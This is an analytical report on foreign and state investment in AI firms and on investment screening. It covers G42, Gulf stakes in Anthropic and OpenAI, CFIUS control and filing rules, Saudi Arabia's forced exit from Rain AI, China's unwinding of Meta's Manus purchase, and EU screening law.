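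G42's ties to China had made it an awkward partner for an American company. It used equipment from Huawei, the Chinese manufacturer that the US government regards as a security threat, and its investment arm had owned shares in ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok. American intelligence agencies had warned that G42 might have supplied technology that helped China's military. In January 2024 the chairman of the House of Representatives' committee on China asked the Commerce Department to consider export restrictions on the company.

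By then G42 had begun to move away from China and toward the United States. Peng Xiao told the Financial Times in December 2023 that the company could not work with both countries and would phase out Chinese hardware. Its investment arm sold its Chinese holdings, including ByteDance. The American government took part in the talks over Microsoft's investment in G42, and the two companies gave the American and Emirati governments binding assurances about security. G42 agreed to remove Chinese equipment from its operations.

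G42 belongs to one of the richest ruling families in the world and did not need Microsoft's $1.5 billion. It needed American chips and software, which Washington could have denied it. In this case the United States, which hosts most of Abu Dhabi's AI investments, changed the investor's conduct. People who worry about Gulf money in American labs tend to expect the shareholder to influence the company's home country instead. G42 is a founder of MGX, so the American pressure reached one of the companies behind the stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic.

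G42's promises did not bind other Emirati companies, which could still buy from China. In July 2024, two Republican House committee chairmen asked for an intelligence assessment of G42's Chinese ties before the Microsoft partnership went further. G42's involvement was later a "sticking point" in a CFIUS review of a deal involving the AI chipmaker Cerebras, according to press reports cited by two senators in 2026. American influence over G42 depends on the company's need for American technology, and would weaken if China could supply equally good chips.

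### Anthropic's change of course

Anthropic at first ruled out money from the Gulf on moral and national security grounds, according to Semafor. When the bankrupt crypto exchange FTX sold its Anthropic shares in 2024, Anthropic reportedly objected to Saudi buyers, but a Mubadala company bought the largest block, for about $500 million.

In July 2025 Wired published a memo in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told staff that the company would now seek Gulf investment. He estimated that $100 billion or more was available in the Middle East and thought it would be much harder to stay at the frontier without some of it. He admitted that the money would probably enrich dictators and said he was unhappy about this. Anthropic planned to accept purely financial investments, which gave investors no say over the company. Six weeks later the Qatar Investment Authority (QIA) was among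 the investors in Anthropic's September funding round. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Stake Propels Qatar’s $524 Billion Fund Deeper Into AI* (2025) described Gulf state money as a source that Anthropic had "previously ignored".

Amodei saw that his own plan had a weakness, because an investor without votes could still hint that it might invest in the next round. A company that hoped for the money would then find it harder to refuse favours, such as building large data centres in the Gulf. He had argued against such data centres because he did not want authoritarian governments to control part of the AI supply chain. His worry about investors' influence was reasonable in 2025, but it seems less pressing now that Anthropic is a public company with well over $100 billion in cash. A long fall in AI share prices could bring it back.

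CEPA objects more broadly that the American armed forces increasingly depend on models from private companies, some of which are partly owned by foreign governments. The UAE has promised to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States and Qatar $1.2 trillion. CEPA thinks the United States accepts these sums more as a political choice than out of financial need, and Anthropic's oversubscribed listing gives this view some support, at least for 2026. However, CEPA does not identify a decision at any lab that a Gulf shareholder has changed. Its example of government pressure on a lab is the Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic as a "supply chain risk" after the company refused to drop limits on the use of its models for autonomous weapons and mass surveillance.

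The moral objection is harder to answer because it does not depend on voting rights. If the UAE's rulers should not profit from AI, then MGX's $20 billion gain is objectionable even if MGX never votes its shares. The Pentagon objected to Libya's shares in Fiat on the same grounds. The usual reply is that the Emirates is an American partner and that its money would otherwise go elsewhere, perhaps to Chinese labs. That may be true, but it is a strategic reason to accept the money, and the UAE's rulers would still profit.

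### The purchase of 49% of World Liberty Financial

In January 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that an investment vehicle backed by Tahnoon had agreed to buy 49% of World Liberty Financial, the Trump family's crypto company, for $500 million. The deal was signed four days before Trump's inauguration in January 2025. Senators Elizabeth Warren and Andy Kim wrote to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who chairs CFIUS, that the deal directed $187 million to Trump family entities and gave two of the five board seats to executives who also held positions at G42. The Senate Banking Committee (2026) published their letter in February.

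The senators asked whether the purchase needed a CFIUS review, whether the parties had notified the committee and whether Bessent had discussed the matter with the White House. They feared that the UAE, or China through G42, might gain access to the personal data of World Liberty's customers. They also noted reports that the UAE had lobbied for the Treasury's new fast track for foreign investors. It appeared to them that CFIUS had not known about the purchase.

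The World Liberty deal raises the suspicion that the money secured the UAE's access to chips. Trump's administration reached its chip agreement with the UAE about four months after the deal was signed. MGX also used World Liberty's digital dollar to pay for a $2 billion investment in the crypto exchange Binance. A company spokesman denied that the World Liberty deal had any link to chip policy and said that Trump had no part in it. Trump told reporters that he had not known about the deal and that his sons handled the business.

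There is no public proof of an exchange like the one in the Costa Rican memo, and Washington had other reasons to agree, since the UAE had also offered enormous investments and G42's break with China. Tahnoon's vehicle paid $500 million for 49% of World Liberty, whose owners included the incoming president's family, and got two board seats. MGX probably spent far more on Anthropic and got perhaps 2% of the votes and no known board seat. A state that wanted to change American chip policy would find the World Liberty stake far more useful, and the rules on foreign investment in AI labs would not stop such a purchase.

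### One shareholder in three rival labs

MGX owns shares in Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI's parent company. Economists call an investor with stakes in competing firms a common owner. MGX is also a partner in the French campus where Mistral will have priority access to computing power. Other common owners include the investment firms Coatue, D1 and D.E. Shaw, which hold shares in both Anthropic and OpenAI, according to Institutional Investor.

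Economists expect a common owner to want less competition. If Anthropic cuts its prices to win customers from OpenAI, a shareholder in Anthropic alone may gain, but a shareholder in both loses on one side much of what it gains on the other. In the standard model, which Julio Rotemberg proposed in the 1980s, the managers of lab A maximize its profit plus a fraction κ of the profit of lab B. The fraction depends on who owns A and who has influence over its managers:

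κ = Σ(γ × b) / Σ(γ × a)

For each shareholder in A, a is its share of A's profit, b is its share of B's profit, and γ is its influence over A's managers. If one shareholder has all the influence over A's managers and owns equal shares of both labs, κ is 1 and the labs act as if they had merged. If nobody with influence over A owns any of B, κ is 0 and they compete as usual.

Suppose that the founders own 10% of lab A and none of lab B and have half of the influence at A, while a state fund such as MGX owns 2% of each lab and has 1.6% of the influence at A. Ignoring other shareholders, κ is about 0.006, so A's managers would value a dollar of B's profit at about 0.6 cents. Including other common owners would raise the figure somewhat. On these assumptions, MGX would have a motive to soften competition between the labs but very little influence with which to do it.

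The evidence from other industries is mixed. José Azar, Martin Schmalz and Isabel Tecu estimated in 2018 that common ownership by large fund managers had raised American air fares by 3 to 7%. Patrick Dennis, Kristopher Gerardi and Carola Schenone re-examined the data in 2022 and attributed the pattern to the airlines' market shares, not their ownership. Theory is less clear about research than about prices. A common owner has reason to discourage research that merely takes customers from its other companies, but to encourage research whose results those companies can copy. Labs do both kinds, so it is hard to say how cross-holdings affect an AI race.

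A common owner could also carry information between its companies. A fund that saw the private accounts of both OpenAI and Anthropic might learn their spending plans well before either published them. OpenAI has tried to prevent this. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said under oath in the litigation with Musk that investors with continuing access to OpenAI's confidential information would lose that access if they made non-passive investments in competitors. American antitrust law also generally forbids the same person to be a director of two competing companies, and officials apply this rule to an investor that appoints different people to each board. So a state fund with shares in three labs has a good reason to remain a passive shareholder in all of them, since a board seat at one could end its access to information about another.

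## The forced Saudi exit from Rain AI and how the United States screens state investors

The United States has made a Saudi state fund sell shares it already owned in Rain AI, a small San Francisco company, as Britain made Kuwait sell shares in BP.

Rain AI, then called Rain Neuromorphics, was designing AI chips inspired by the way the brain works. In February 2022 it announced that it had raised $25 million (Rain Neuromorphics, 2022). The lead investor was Prosperity7, a $1 billion venture capital fund controlled by Saudi Aramco, the state oil company. Sam Altman also invested, and his company, OpenAI, agreed to buy $51 million of Rain's chips, according to The Decoder. By the end of November 2023, Prosperity7 had sold its shares to Grep VC, a Silicon Valley investment firm. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) had told it to sell its stake, according to Bloomberg's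 *US Compels Saudi Fund to Exit AI Chip Startup Backed by Altman* (2023).

Little else about the case is public. Bloomberg attributed its account of the order to people who asked not to be named because the information was private. CFIUS said it could not comment, and none of the other parties replied. Bloomberg did not report how much of Rain the fund had owned, whether it had a board seat, what price it got or why the committee objected. It is also unclear whether the companies notified CFIUS of the investment or the committee found it independently.

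Bloomberg reported that Washington was worried about Gulf investors' ties to China, where Aramco had invested billions of dollars in energy. The United States had also banned sales of the most advanced AI chips to China. The committee presumably feared that a Saudi shareholder might pass Rain's designs to a Chinese partner. There is no public evidence that Prosperity7 did this or planned to, and Rain's technology was still at an early stage.

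In 2022 the committee had already stopped Saudi Arabia's Public Investment Fund from buying control of Union Station, Washington's main railway station, and Saudi officials complained strongly to the Biden administration. Hoffman (2025), in *Tensions between US, Saudi Arabia ease as more deals struck*, reports that relations had improved a good deal by November 2025. Donald Trump had named Saudi Arabia a major non-NATO ally and agreed to sell it fighter jets. Aimen Mir, who ran CFIUS for nearly a decade, expected this to make Saudi investment easier. The Saudi-backed company HUMAIN has since bought into xAI, a much more important company than Rain. The committee might therefore approve the Rain investment today, though the law has hardly changed.

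### How CFIUS got its powers

CFIUS is a committee of several government departments, led by the Treasury. When President Ford set it up in 1975, it could study foreign investments but had no power to stop them. In 1988 Congress let the president block or undo a foreign takeover that threatened national security. British officials had worried about such a power during Kuwait's purchase of BP shares.

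Such an order must still come from the president, but companies usually abandon or undo a deal before the committee asks for one. In 2025 Trump issued two orders, one requiring the Chinese company Suirui to sell an American firm, Jupiter Systems. That year companies abandoned seven other deals because CFIUS either could find no conditions that would remove the risk or proposed conditions that the companies refused. These figures come from the law firm Wiley's summary, *CFIUS 2025 Annual Report*. Prosperity7 presumably gave up its stake in Rain without an order, since there is no public presidential order about Rain.

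For thirty years the committee could review only deals that gave a foreigner control of an American business. A foreign investor could buy a small stake in a chip designer, take a board seat and read its technical papers without any review. In 2018 Congress passed the Foreign Investment Risk Review Modernization Act (FIRRMA), which, according to the text on GovInfo, extended the committee's power to some minority investments, some purchases of land, and changes in existing investors' rights. The Treasury Department's *Provisions Pertaining to Certain Investments in the United States by Foreign Persons* (2020) put most of these changes into effect in February 2020.

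### Control, access and passive holdings

*§ 800.208 Control*, in the online Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR), defines control without setting a minimum ownership percentage. A foreign investor has control if it has the power to decide important matters at a company, "whether or not exercised". These matters include making large expenditures, choosing new lines of business, closing a research site, dismissing senior managers and handling secret technical information. The power may come from a majority of votes, a contract or a "special share", which would include a golden share.

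The examples attached to the definition show that the size of a stake matters little. A foreign company that owns 9% of an American business and can veto the dismissal of its senior executives controls that business. A company with 13% and one of seven board seats does not, if its only other rights are the usual protections for minority investors, such as a veto over the sale of the whole business. An investor with 20% does not have control if it has signed an irrevocable agreement to stay passive. Libya, with 15% of Fiat's shares and two of its 25 board seats, might well not have controlled Fiat under this definition.

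The committee also considers whether several investors belong to the same state. This could matter for Singapore, whose state investors, GIC and Temasek, both own shares in Anthropic. Their combined holding is probably too small to count as control.

The 2018 reform added a second test, for investments that fall short of control. It applies to American companies that deal in critical technology, critical infrastructure or sensitive personal data, which the rules call TID businesses. Under FindLaw's *§ 31.800.211 Covered investment*, CFIUS can review a minority stake in such a company if it gives the foreign investor any of the following:

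- access to important technical information that is not public;
- a seat on the board, the right to nominate a director, or the right to send an observer;
- a part in decisions about the company's critical technology, infrastructure or sensitive data, other than by voting its shares.

Investors from a short list of close allies are exempt from this second test, though CFIUS can still review them if they take control.

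Neither test covers a purely passive stake. The control rules exempt holdings of 10% or less of the votes if the investor bought them "solely for the purpose of passive investment", so an investor who holds 5% but plans to influence the company does not qualify for the exemption.

### When investors must file

Most filings with CFIUS are voluntary. Companies file because the president can undo an unreviewed deal years later, but normally not one that CFIUS has cleared. eCFR's *§ 800.401 Mandatory declarations* requires filing in two situations, at least 30 days before the deal closes.

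One rule requires the parties to file with CFIUS if a foreign investor acquires a substantial interest in a TID business and a foreign state has a substantial interest in the investor. eCFR's *§ 800.244 Substantial interest* sets the thresholds at 25% or more of the votes in the American company and 49% or more of the votes in the investor. If the investor is a partnership with a general partner, the 49% threshold applies to the state's stake in the general partner. A state could therefore supply nearly all of a fund's money without triggering the rule, as long as it held less than 49% of the general partner.

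The other concerns technology. Whatever the size of the stake, the parties must file if the American company makes critical technology that it would need a government licence to export to the investor, and the investor is getting control or the kind of access described above. A Treasury Department rule in September 2020 introduced this export test in place of a list of industries, though one example in the regulation still relies on the old list.

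In guidance that Covington (2023) quotes, the Treasury said that the deal closes on the first day any ownership passes to the investor. The parties therefore have to file 30 days before that day, even if the investor gets its board seat only after the review.

### A state fund buys into a lab

Suppose a foreign government that is not an exempt ally wholly owns a fund, and the fund wants shares in an American frontier lab. Suppose also that the lab is a TID business, as it will be if it holds enough sensitive data about its users or if American export rules control its technology.

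The fund begins by buying 3% of the lab in non-voting shares. It gets no technical briefings, no place at board meetings and no say in the lab's decisions, so CFIUS cannot review the purchase and nobody has to file. Regular access to the lab's accounts would not change this, because financial results do not count as technical information, but an early look at the design of an unreleased model would. Most of the Gulf and Singaporean holdings in American labs probably resemble this first purchase.

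The lab then lets the fund send an observer to its board. The observer hears the discussions and sees the papers but cannot vote, and the fund still owns 3%. CFIUS can now review the investment, because the 2018 reform covers this change in the fund's rights. Filing is compulsory only if the lab makes critical technology that needs an export licence for the fund's country. A company that designs advanced chips may well need such a licence, at least for the Gulf. For a lab, it depends on how the export rules treat its models, its software and any chips it designs. If the lab is a TID business only because of the personal data it holds, filing remains voluntary.

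If CFIUS clears the observer, the fund can increase its stake somewhat without another review. In an official example reproduced by CustomsMobile, an investor with a 4% stake and a board observer passes a review and later buys another 5% with no new rights. The committee does not treat the second purchase as a new investment to review.

Finally, the fund raises its share of the votes to 26% and takes a full board seat. CFIUS can review this whether or not 26% amounts to control. Filing is mandatory regardless of what technology the lab makes, because the fund has more than 25% of the votes and a foreign state owns more than 49% of the fund.

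The threshold counts votes, and in a company with Anthropic's share structure, 26% of the equity might bring only about 18% of the votes on general matters. A fund could then own a quarter of the lab and have a director on the board without having to file under the rule for state investors. It would have to file only if the export test applied. CFIUS could still review the deal, but it would have to learn about it first.

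This gives funds and labs a strong reason to keep stakes passive. In 2025, three lapses in government funding paused the committee's deadlines for more than 120 days in total, and few labs would want to delay a funding round that long. A fund that mainly wants profits can avoid the problem by giving up the board seat. The law probably affects the terms investors ask for more than it affects which investors buy.

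### Conditions and enforcement

A filing can be a short declaration, which CFIUS assesses in 30 days, or a full notice. A notice leads to a review of up to 45 days and often to an investigation of up to 45 more. In 2025 companies submitted 140 declarations, 51 of them compulsory, and 207 notices. Investors from China accounted for the most notices (33), followed by investors from Japan (23) and the United Arab Emirates (18).

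If CFIUS sees a risk it can manage, it negotiates a mitigation agreement, a binding contract in which the companies accept conditions in exchange for approval. Such agreements may keep the investor away from certain technology, limit its role on the board, or require the companies to put American citizens in sensitive jobs or pay for an outside monitor. For a state fund, the simplest condition is to give up the rights that brought the deal under review.

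Under rules that the Treasury adopted in November 2024, CFIUS can give companies as little as three business days to respond when it proposes such terms, and it can reject their filing if they miss the deadline, according to Dechert's *2026 FDI and National Security Review* (2026). The rules also let CFIUS demand more information about whether companies are keeping their promises.

The committee seems to have been less strict about enforcement in 2025. It signed 15 new agreements, ended 23 old ones, made about half as many site visits as the year before, and disclosed no fines. Some of the old agreements may have outlived their purpose, and fewer visits do not prove that companies were breaking their promises. But a promise to keep an investor away from a lab's secrets is hard to check from outside, and a foreign government has more to gain from breaking it than an ordinary shareholder.

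### The fast track for allied investors

In February 2025 Trump issued the America First Investment Policy. It called for closer scrutiny of Chinese money and a fast track for investment in advanced technology from allies and partners, explicitly including sovereign funds, as Pillsbury explains. To qualify, these investors had to "avoid partnering with United States foreign adversaries", as quoted in HSF Kramer's *Observations on the CFIUS Known Investor Program* (2026). The policy offered other investors from allies and partners a bargain much like the one G42 had already made to work with Microsoft.

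The fast track is called the Known Investor Program. Foreign investors would give CFIUS detailed information about themselves in advance, so its staff would not have to start from scratch on each deal. The Treasury announced the program in May 2025 and, according to CFIUS, has since been testing it with some of the most frequent filers. In February 2026 the Treasury published its plans and asked for public comments by 18 March.

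Cleary Trade Watch (2026) lists the 15 proposed conditions for entry. An investor must have filed at least three deals with CFIUS in the past three years, completed the process for at least one, and expect to file another within a year. Its headquarters cannot be in China, Russia, Iran, North Korea, Cuba or Venezuela under Nicolás Maduro, the president named in the policy, who has since been removed. The governments of these countries may not own more than 10% of the investor or have the right to appoint a director, and none of its directors or officers may be nationals of these countries. It must not knowingly use equipment from companies on certain American blacklists, which include Huawei.

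Investors would also have to show what the Treasury calls "verifiable distance" from those countries. Sidley's *U.S. Treasury Publishes Its Proposal* (2026) lists the information required, such as holdings of 10% or more in Chinese companies, planned investments over the next two years and any subsidies from those countries' governments. The entry conditions deal mostly with who owns and runs the investor. An investor with billions of dollars in Chinese industry, like Aramco, could meet them and still have to convince the committee that it was distant enough from China.

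Sidley's lawyers doubted whether the benefits would justify applying. Known investors would get no automatic approval, and the Treasury had not promised shorter deadlines or fewer questions. The program is also of little use to a sovereign fund that buys only small passive stakes in labs, because it has nothing to file. It would mostly help the funds that deserve the most attention, those that want board seats or large holdings.

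The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a Washington research institute that takes a hard line on China, objected that the program would speed up reviews of honest investors and do nothing about dishonest ones. Its response to the Treasury, *Strengthening Transparency, Eligibility, and Jurisdictional Scope in Foreign Investment Reviews* (Swift and Soh, 2026), describes how owners hide behind American shell companies. In 2015 the Chinese group Fosun bought Wright USA, an insurer of American intelligence officers, and got access to their personal details before CFIUS reviewed the deal. In 2016 Canyon Bridge, a new Silicon Valley investment firm funded by the Chinese state, offered $1.3 billion for the chipmaker Lattice. Trump blocked the purchase in 2017.

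Swift and Soh want the government to make American companies disclose their real owners, as Congress intended in the Corporate Transparency Act. They say the Treasury has exempted more than 99% of the companies the law was meant to cover. They also want to keep out investors from countries that Washington classes as non-market economies or that help its adversaries avoid sanctions. Taken literally, the sanctions test could exclude Singapore's state investors, GIC and Temasek, since Swift and Soh name Singapore as a place where middlemen arrange sales of sanctioned oil to China.

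They overstate one part of the problem when they write that adversaries can escape review entirely by setting up an American company. The legal test covers indirect power, so a Delaware firm under Chinese control is still a foreign investor. For this reason, Lattice and Canyon Bridge's lawyers persuaded Canyon Bridge to file. Shell companies do make foreign owners harder to find, which is a serious difficulty when more than two million companies are formed in the United States each year.

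CSIS's *Foreign Investment Attraction and CFIUS* describes a related case in which one German-registered drug company tried to buy another that had American operations. CFIUS raised concerns because a Chinese investment firm owned the buyer. An investor's country of registration is a poor guide to who is behind it, whether or not that country is an ally.

In September 2026 the program was still a pilot, and a Treasury official expected to introduce it in 2027, according to *US expects to introduce fast-track foreign investment next year, official says* (Fitzgerald, 2026). The administration has also floated a joint "Board of Investment" with China to discuss which kinds of investment are harmless. Dechert describes the idea as undefined and says it has not yet affected the committee's powers.

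### Influence without rights, and decisions without reasons

CFIUS reviews the rights an investor gets. The hints about the next funding round that worried Amodei at Anthropic give an investor no rights, so the law doesn't cover them. A formal agreement to trade money for a data centre might count as involvement in the lab's decisions, but CFIUS would struggle to prove that an unspoken agreement existed.

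The committee also has little power over companies that foreigners start themselves. These "greenfield investments" generally escape review unless they involve land near a sensitive site. A foreign state could therefore found an AI lab in San Francisco and hire researchers away from OpenAI without review, whereas buying a quarter of OpenAI would require a filing. Trump promised in his policy to work with Congress on this gap, and Swift and Soh want the law extended to sensitive industries. For AI, this seems to me the gap most worth closing, because so much of a lab's value is in what its staff know.

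The secrecy of the committee's decisions is harder to judge. Companies give the committee trade secrets when they file, and it assesses their deals using intelligence that it cannot publish, so some confidentiality is unavoidable. But the public learns only the yearly totals. The British government, by contrast, published the terms that it imposed on Kuwait in the BP case. The Saudi fund may have been told why it had to leave Rain, but no other investor was. Another Gulf fund could not tell whether the committee objected to Prosperity7's Chinese connections, its rights at Rain or simply its nationality.

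That uncertainty may suit Washington, since investors who do not know what the committee will allow will tend to avoid deals it might block. It also makes it easy for other governments to conclude that the committee's decisions depend on politics, and the change in Saudi Arabia's treatment between 2023 and 2025 gives them some reason to think so.

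## China's ban on Meta's purchase of Manus, and screening in Europe

In April 2026 China ordered Meta to undo its purchase of the AI company Manus, which it had bought four months earlier for about $2 billion. Manus was registered in Singapore, and the Chinese state had no known stake in it. Governments usually keep golden shares so that they can block sales like this one, but China intervened without one.

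### A start-up leaves China

Manus makes an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks such as market research or coding with little supervision. It is not a frontier lab, since its software runs on large language models built by Western companies (Crellin, 2026, *China blocks Meta's $2B acquisition of AI startup Manus*). Chinese state media had nonetheless celebrated it as the country's next DeepSeek, according to the law firm O'Melveny (2026, *China Unwinds Meta's Acquisition of Manus*).

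The most careful chronology is in Chambers' *Offshore shell onshore roots*, an analysis from the viewpoint of a Chinese disputes lawyer. Engineers at Beijing Butterfly Effect Technology, a company set up in 2022, developed the early version of Manus. The founder, Xiao Hong, still held 28% of the company in early 2025. A Singaporean company with nearly the same name was set up in about 2023 and became the official developer of Manus.

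Manus launched in March 2025. The next month Benchmark, a Silicon Valley venture capital firm, led a $75 million funding round, and a Benchmark partner joined Manus's board. In July Manus closed its Chinese offices, cut dozens of jobs and moved its core staff to Singapore. Crellin writes that the move let Manus avoid American limits on investment in Chinese AI firms and Chinese limits on sending intellectual property and capital abroad. By December it had 105 employees in Singapore, Tokyo and San Francisco.

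On 29 December 2025 Manus announced that it was joining Meta. The companies never disclosed the price, which the press put at between $2 billion and $2.5 billion. Meta said there would be "no continuing Chinese ownership".

China's commerce ministry said on 8 January 2026 that it would assess whether the deal complied with Chinese rules on technology exports, data transfers, overseas investment and cross-border mergers. In March, newspapers reported that two of Manus's leaders could not leave China. The Financial Times described this as a travel ban, while the Wall Street Journal called it guidance rather than a formal ban. The ministry said it was not aware of the situation.

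On 27 April, an office of the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the state planning agency, prohibited foreign investment in the "Manus acquisition project" and ordered the parties to revoke the deal, in the English wording of Xinhua's *China announces decision ordering revocation of Manus acquisition deal* (2026). The one-sentence decision gave no reasons. According to O'Melveny, China had never before used its 2021 security review rules to undo a completed deal.

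### Giving the company back

Meta said its purchase had "complied fully with applicable law", but it did not contest the order. In June it cut Manus off from its internal data and told its staff to move their Manus projects to other systems (The Next Web, 2026). Manus's early investors, including the Chinese technology group Tencent and the venture firms HSG and ZhenFund, planned to buy the company back for $2 billion, according to The Business Times' *Manus original investors plan to buy back AI firm from Meta* (2026). What Meta received in the end is unclear.

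In August Manus warned users that it would delete some of the data from its time under Meta. They had until 24 August to save their work, according to The Next Web's *China would not let Meta keep Manus*. On 1 September Manus became independent again under the same three founders, according to 智东西's *超33亿元！Manus拿下国内Agent创企最大单笔融资，腾讯投了* (2026).

The company has done well since. In October its parent raised more than $500 million from investors including Tencent, HSG and ZhenFund, in a round led by Boyu Capital and IDG Capital, according to AsiaOne's *Manus raises more than $639m after Meta exit* (2026), which gives the headline figure in Singapore dollars. Bloomberg had reported in September that Manus was seeking a valuation of $4 billion, about twice what Meta paid. Benchmark is not among the investors named in the round. Manus is also hiring a team to build products for the Chinese market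 and working with Chinese model makers, according to *Manus更新版本，发布智能助手Cue，并招募团队着手面向国内市场开发产品* (可, 2026). It will not begin a Hong Kong listing before 2027.

China therefore got most of what it ordered. Meta cannot give back what its engineers learned in the months they worked alongside Manus, but that knowledge is of little use to Meta if it mainly wanted the staff.

### How Beijing reached a company in Singapore

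The decision rested on China's Measures for the Security Review of Foreign Investment, which took effect in January 2021 (English text in UNCTAD's *Investment Laws Navigator*). Foreign investors must file before investing in military industry or gaining "actual control" of a company in an important sector, such as internet services or key technologies. As in the American rules, an investor can have control with less than half the shares. It does if its votes can significantly affect board or shareholder decisions, or if it has significant influence over the company's staff, finances or technology.

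The NDRC's office has 15 working days to decide whether to review a deal, 30 for a general review and 60 for a special review, which it can extend. It can approve the investment, approve it with conditions or prohibit it. An investor that has already completed a prohibited deal must dispose of the shares or assets and restore the earlier situation. The office can also demand a filing that the parties failed to make.

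These rules cover investment "within the territory" of China, but an American company had bought a Singaporean one. According to Chambers, the office probably relied on the measures' definition of foreign investment as activity conducted "directly or indirectly" in China, under which it could treat the purchase of the Singaporean company as an indirect investment in China.

The decision's wording supports this reading, because it referred to a "project" and did not name Butterfly Effect or any other company. The regulator seems to have regarded the software, the engineers and the earlier work in Beijing as a single project that stayed Chinese when its legal owner changed. Chambers stresses that this is a reconstruction, since the office has published no legal test.

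The strength of the argument depends partly on what Manus still had in China. The law firm Morgan Lewis writes in *The Manus Decision* (2026) that Manus had dissolved its original Chinese company before the sale. If so, Beijing claimed authority over a business whose ties to China were mostly in the past. But in September 2026 an account registered to Beijing Butterfly Effect Technology published Manus's announcements on the Chinese app WeChat, so either the company survived or someone revived the name. If the company survived, Beijing's claim would be fairly ordinary.

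In practice the order worked because the founders and Meta had reasons to obey it. Morgan Lewis points to the founders' families in China, Manus's remaining links there and Meta's commercial interests. Meta earns billions of dollars a year from Chinese companies that advertise abroad. A founder with no relatives in China and a buyer with no Chinese customers could have ignored the order more easily.

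### Why China used this law

China had other laws it could have used instead of the security review. Its list of controlled technologies did not cover AI agents or large language models, according to Morgan Lewis. Even if the list had covered them, O'Melveny's lawyers note that export and data rules gave the government no power to reverse a change of ownership. Competition law did give it that power, but the competition authority would have needed evidence of harm to competition and would have had to publish its reasoning. The security review required neither, and under China's Foreign Investment Law its result cannot be appealed to a court or a higher agency.

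In *The Meta-Manus deal* (Zhou, 2026), a Beijing lawyer guesses that the authorities worried about losing technology, data and skilled people to a rival, and saw the move to Singapore as an attempt to evade Chinese rules. The worry about technology seems the weakest of these motives, because Manus depended on Western models. The precedent probably mattered more. If the sale had gone through, any Chinese start-up could have moved to Singapore, waited a few months and sold itself to an American company. The Chambers analysis welcomes the ban as a warning to founders who build a company with Chinese engineers, data and cheap electricity and then sell it abroad.

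Since the ban, Beijing has been filling gaps in its other laws. *Beijing clarifies outbound investment rules after Manus deal block* (Cheng, 2026) reports that new regulations on Chinese investment abroad took effect on 1 July. In October the government proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including language models and agents. *China won't stop its AI from going global* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) reports that under the proposal, foreigners could still use a Chinese model through a website or app. Beijing would supervise the transfer of the model itself, such as when a company wants to run it on servers abroad.

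### American capital, restricted from both ends

Three days before the Manus decision, Bloomberg's *China to curb US investment in tech companies after Meta deal* reported that Chinese agencies had told several private firms, including the large language model developers Moonshot AI and StepFun, to reject American money unless the government explicitly approved it. Regulators had also decided that ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, should not approve sales of existing shares to American investors without permission, but they had not yet told the company, according to a corrected Reuters summary of the story.

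The report relied on anonymous sources, and neither the agencies nor the companies commented. Nothing in it suggests a published rule, so other firms would have to guess whether the instruction applied to them. The instruction affected companies that were raising money at the time. Moonshot was seeking as much as $1 billion at a valuation of about $18 billion. StepFun, which was considering a listing in Hong Kong, was winding up its foreign entities and moving its capital structure into China.

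The policy reversed Beijing's long practice of encouraging its companies to seek American capital. American pension funds and university endowments had supplied much of the venture capital behind China's technology industry over two decades.

The United States had already restricted American investment in Chinese companies that work on AI, advanced chips and quantum technology, through a Treasury rule in force since 2 January 2025. Americans may not invest in a Chinese company that develops an AI model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a scale that some of the largest models had passed by 2024. They must notify the Treasury if the model was trained with between 10^23 and 10^25 operations. The rule also bans investment in AI meant for military, intelligence or mass surveillance use, however much computation went into training it. It generally exempts publicly traded shares that carry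 no unusual rights.

Suppose an American venture fund wants 3% of a Chinese lab. If the lab has trained a model above the higher threshold, American law forbids the purchase. If its largest model falls between the two thresholds, the fund may buy the shares and must notify the Treasury, but the lab may have to refuse the money until Beijing approves. An American purchase of the whole lab would also need a Chinese security review. Whether the fund is passive makes no difference, though it does under the rules on foreign money in American labs.

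Moving abroad no longer solves Chinese startups' regulatory problems. Morgan Lewis describes how American investors, worried about the Treasury rule, pressed Chinese founders to close their domestic companies, relocate their engineers and stop serving Chinese customers. To Chinese regulators, these steps looked like an organized removal of technology. Beijing then showed that it could still control a relocated company, which gave the Treasury a reason to treat such companies as Chinese. Benchmark's investment in Manus had already led to a Treasury inquiry.

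The American restrictions are likely to grow. In October 2026 the Treasury proposed extending its outbound investment rule to cover biotechnology, supercomputing and hypersonic systems, as well as investment in Russia, Iran, Cuba and North Korea, according to ChinaTechNews' *China calls on US to drop proposed expansion of outbound investment restrictions* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the aim was to stop adversaries "from using U.S. investment to develop critical technologies", as quoted in Stan (2026), *Outbound investment rule widens US curbs on China AI and chip deals*. China's commerce ministry called the proposal discriminatory and reserved the right to retaliate.

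The US government thinks that American investment strengthens Chinese AI, while the Chinese government thinks that it moves Chinese AI to America. Both can be right, because a minority investment in Moonshot pays for computing in China, while the purchase of Manus would have moved a whole team to Meta. Neither government restricts Chinese labs from raising money at home, some of which now comes from the state fund that bought into DeepSeek.

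### What the European Union requires

In 2001, long before China banned Meta's purchase of Manus, the European Commission blocked General Electric's purchase of Honeywell, another American company. American officials had been ready to allow most of the deal, but the Commission could block it because both companies had large sales in Europe. Unlike China, it acted under competition law, published its reasons and had to defend them in court. It has no comparable power over investments that threaten security, which each member state decides on for itself.

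The current EU regulation on investment screening, from 2019, lets each country decide whether to screen investments. It lists AI among the technologies that governments may consider, and they may also consider whether a foreign government controls the investor. Countries that screen must share information about their cases. The Commission can give an opinion, but the national government makes the decision.

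National rules on AI therefore differ. France counts AI as a critical technology when it screens foreign investors. Germany requires a filing when a foreign investor acquires 20% of a company's votes, but only if the company's AI has certain dangerous uses, such as automated cyberattacks, imitating people to spread disinformation, or analysing voices and movements for surveillance. A general-purpose language model could plausibly do most of these things, so the German list may cover more than its drafters expected in 2021.

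In December 2025, the European Parliament and the member states agreed on the content of a revised regulation that will require every member state to have a screening system and to screen foreign investment in a common list of sensitive sectors, including AI, semiconductors and quantum technologies. The revision also covers investors that are based in the EU but controlled from outside it. This closes a gap that became clear in 2023, when the EU's Court of Justice ruled against Hungary for blocking the sale of a gravel quarry to a European company with an owner in Bermuda.

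Countries have 18 months to comply after the regulation enters into force, so the new duties cannot apply before mid-2027. Even then, two governments could judge the same investor differently, because each will still decide its own cases.

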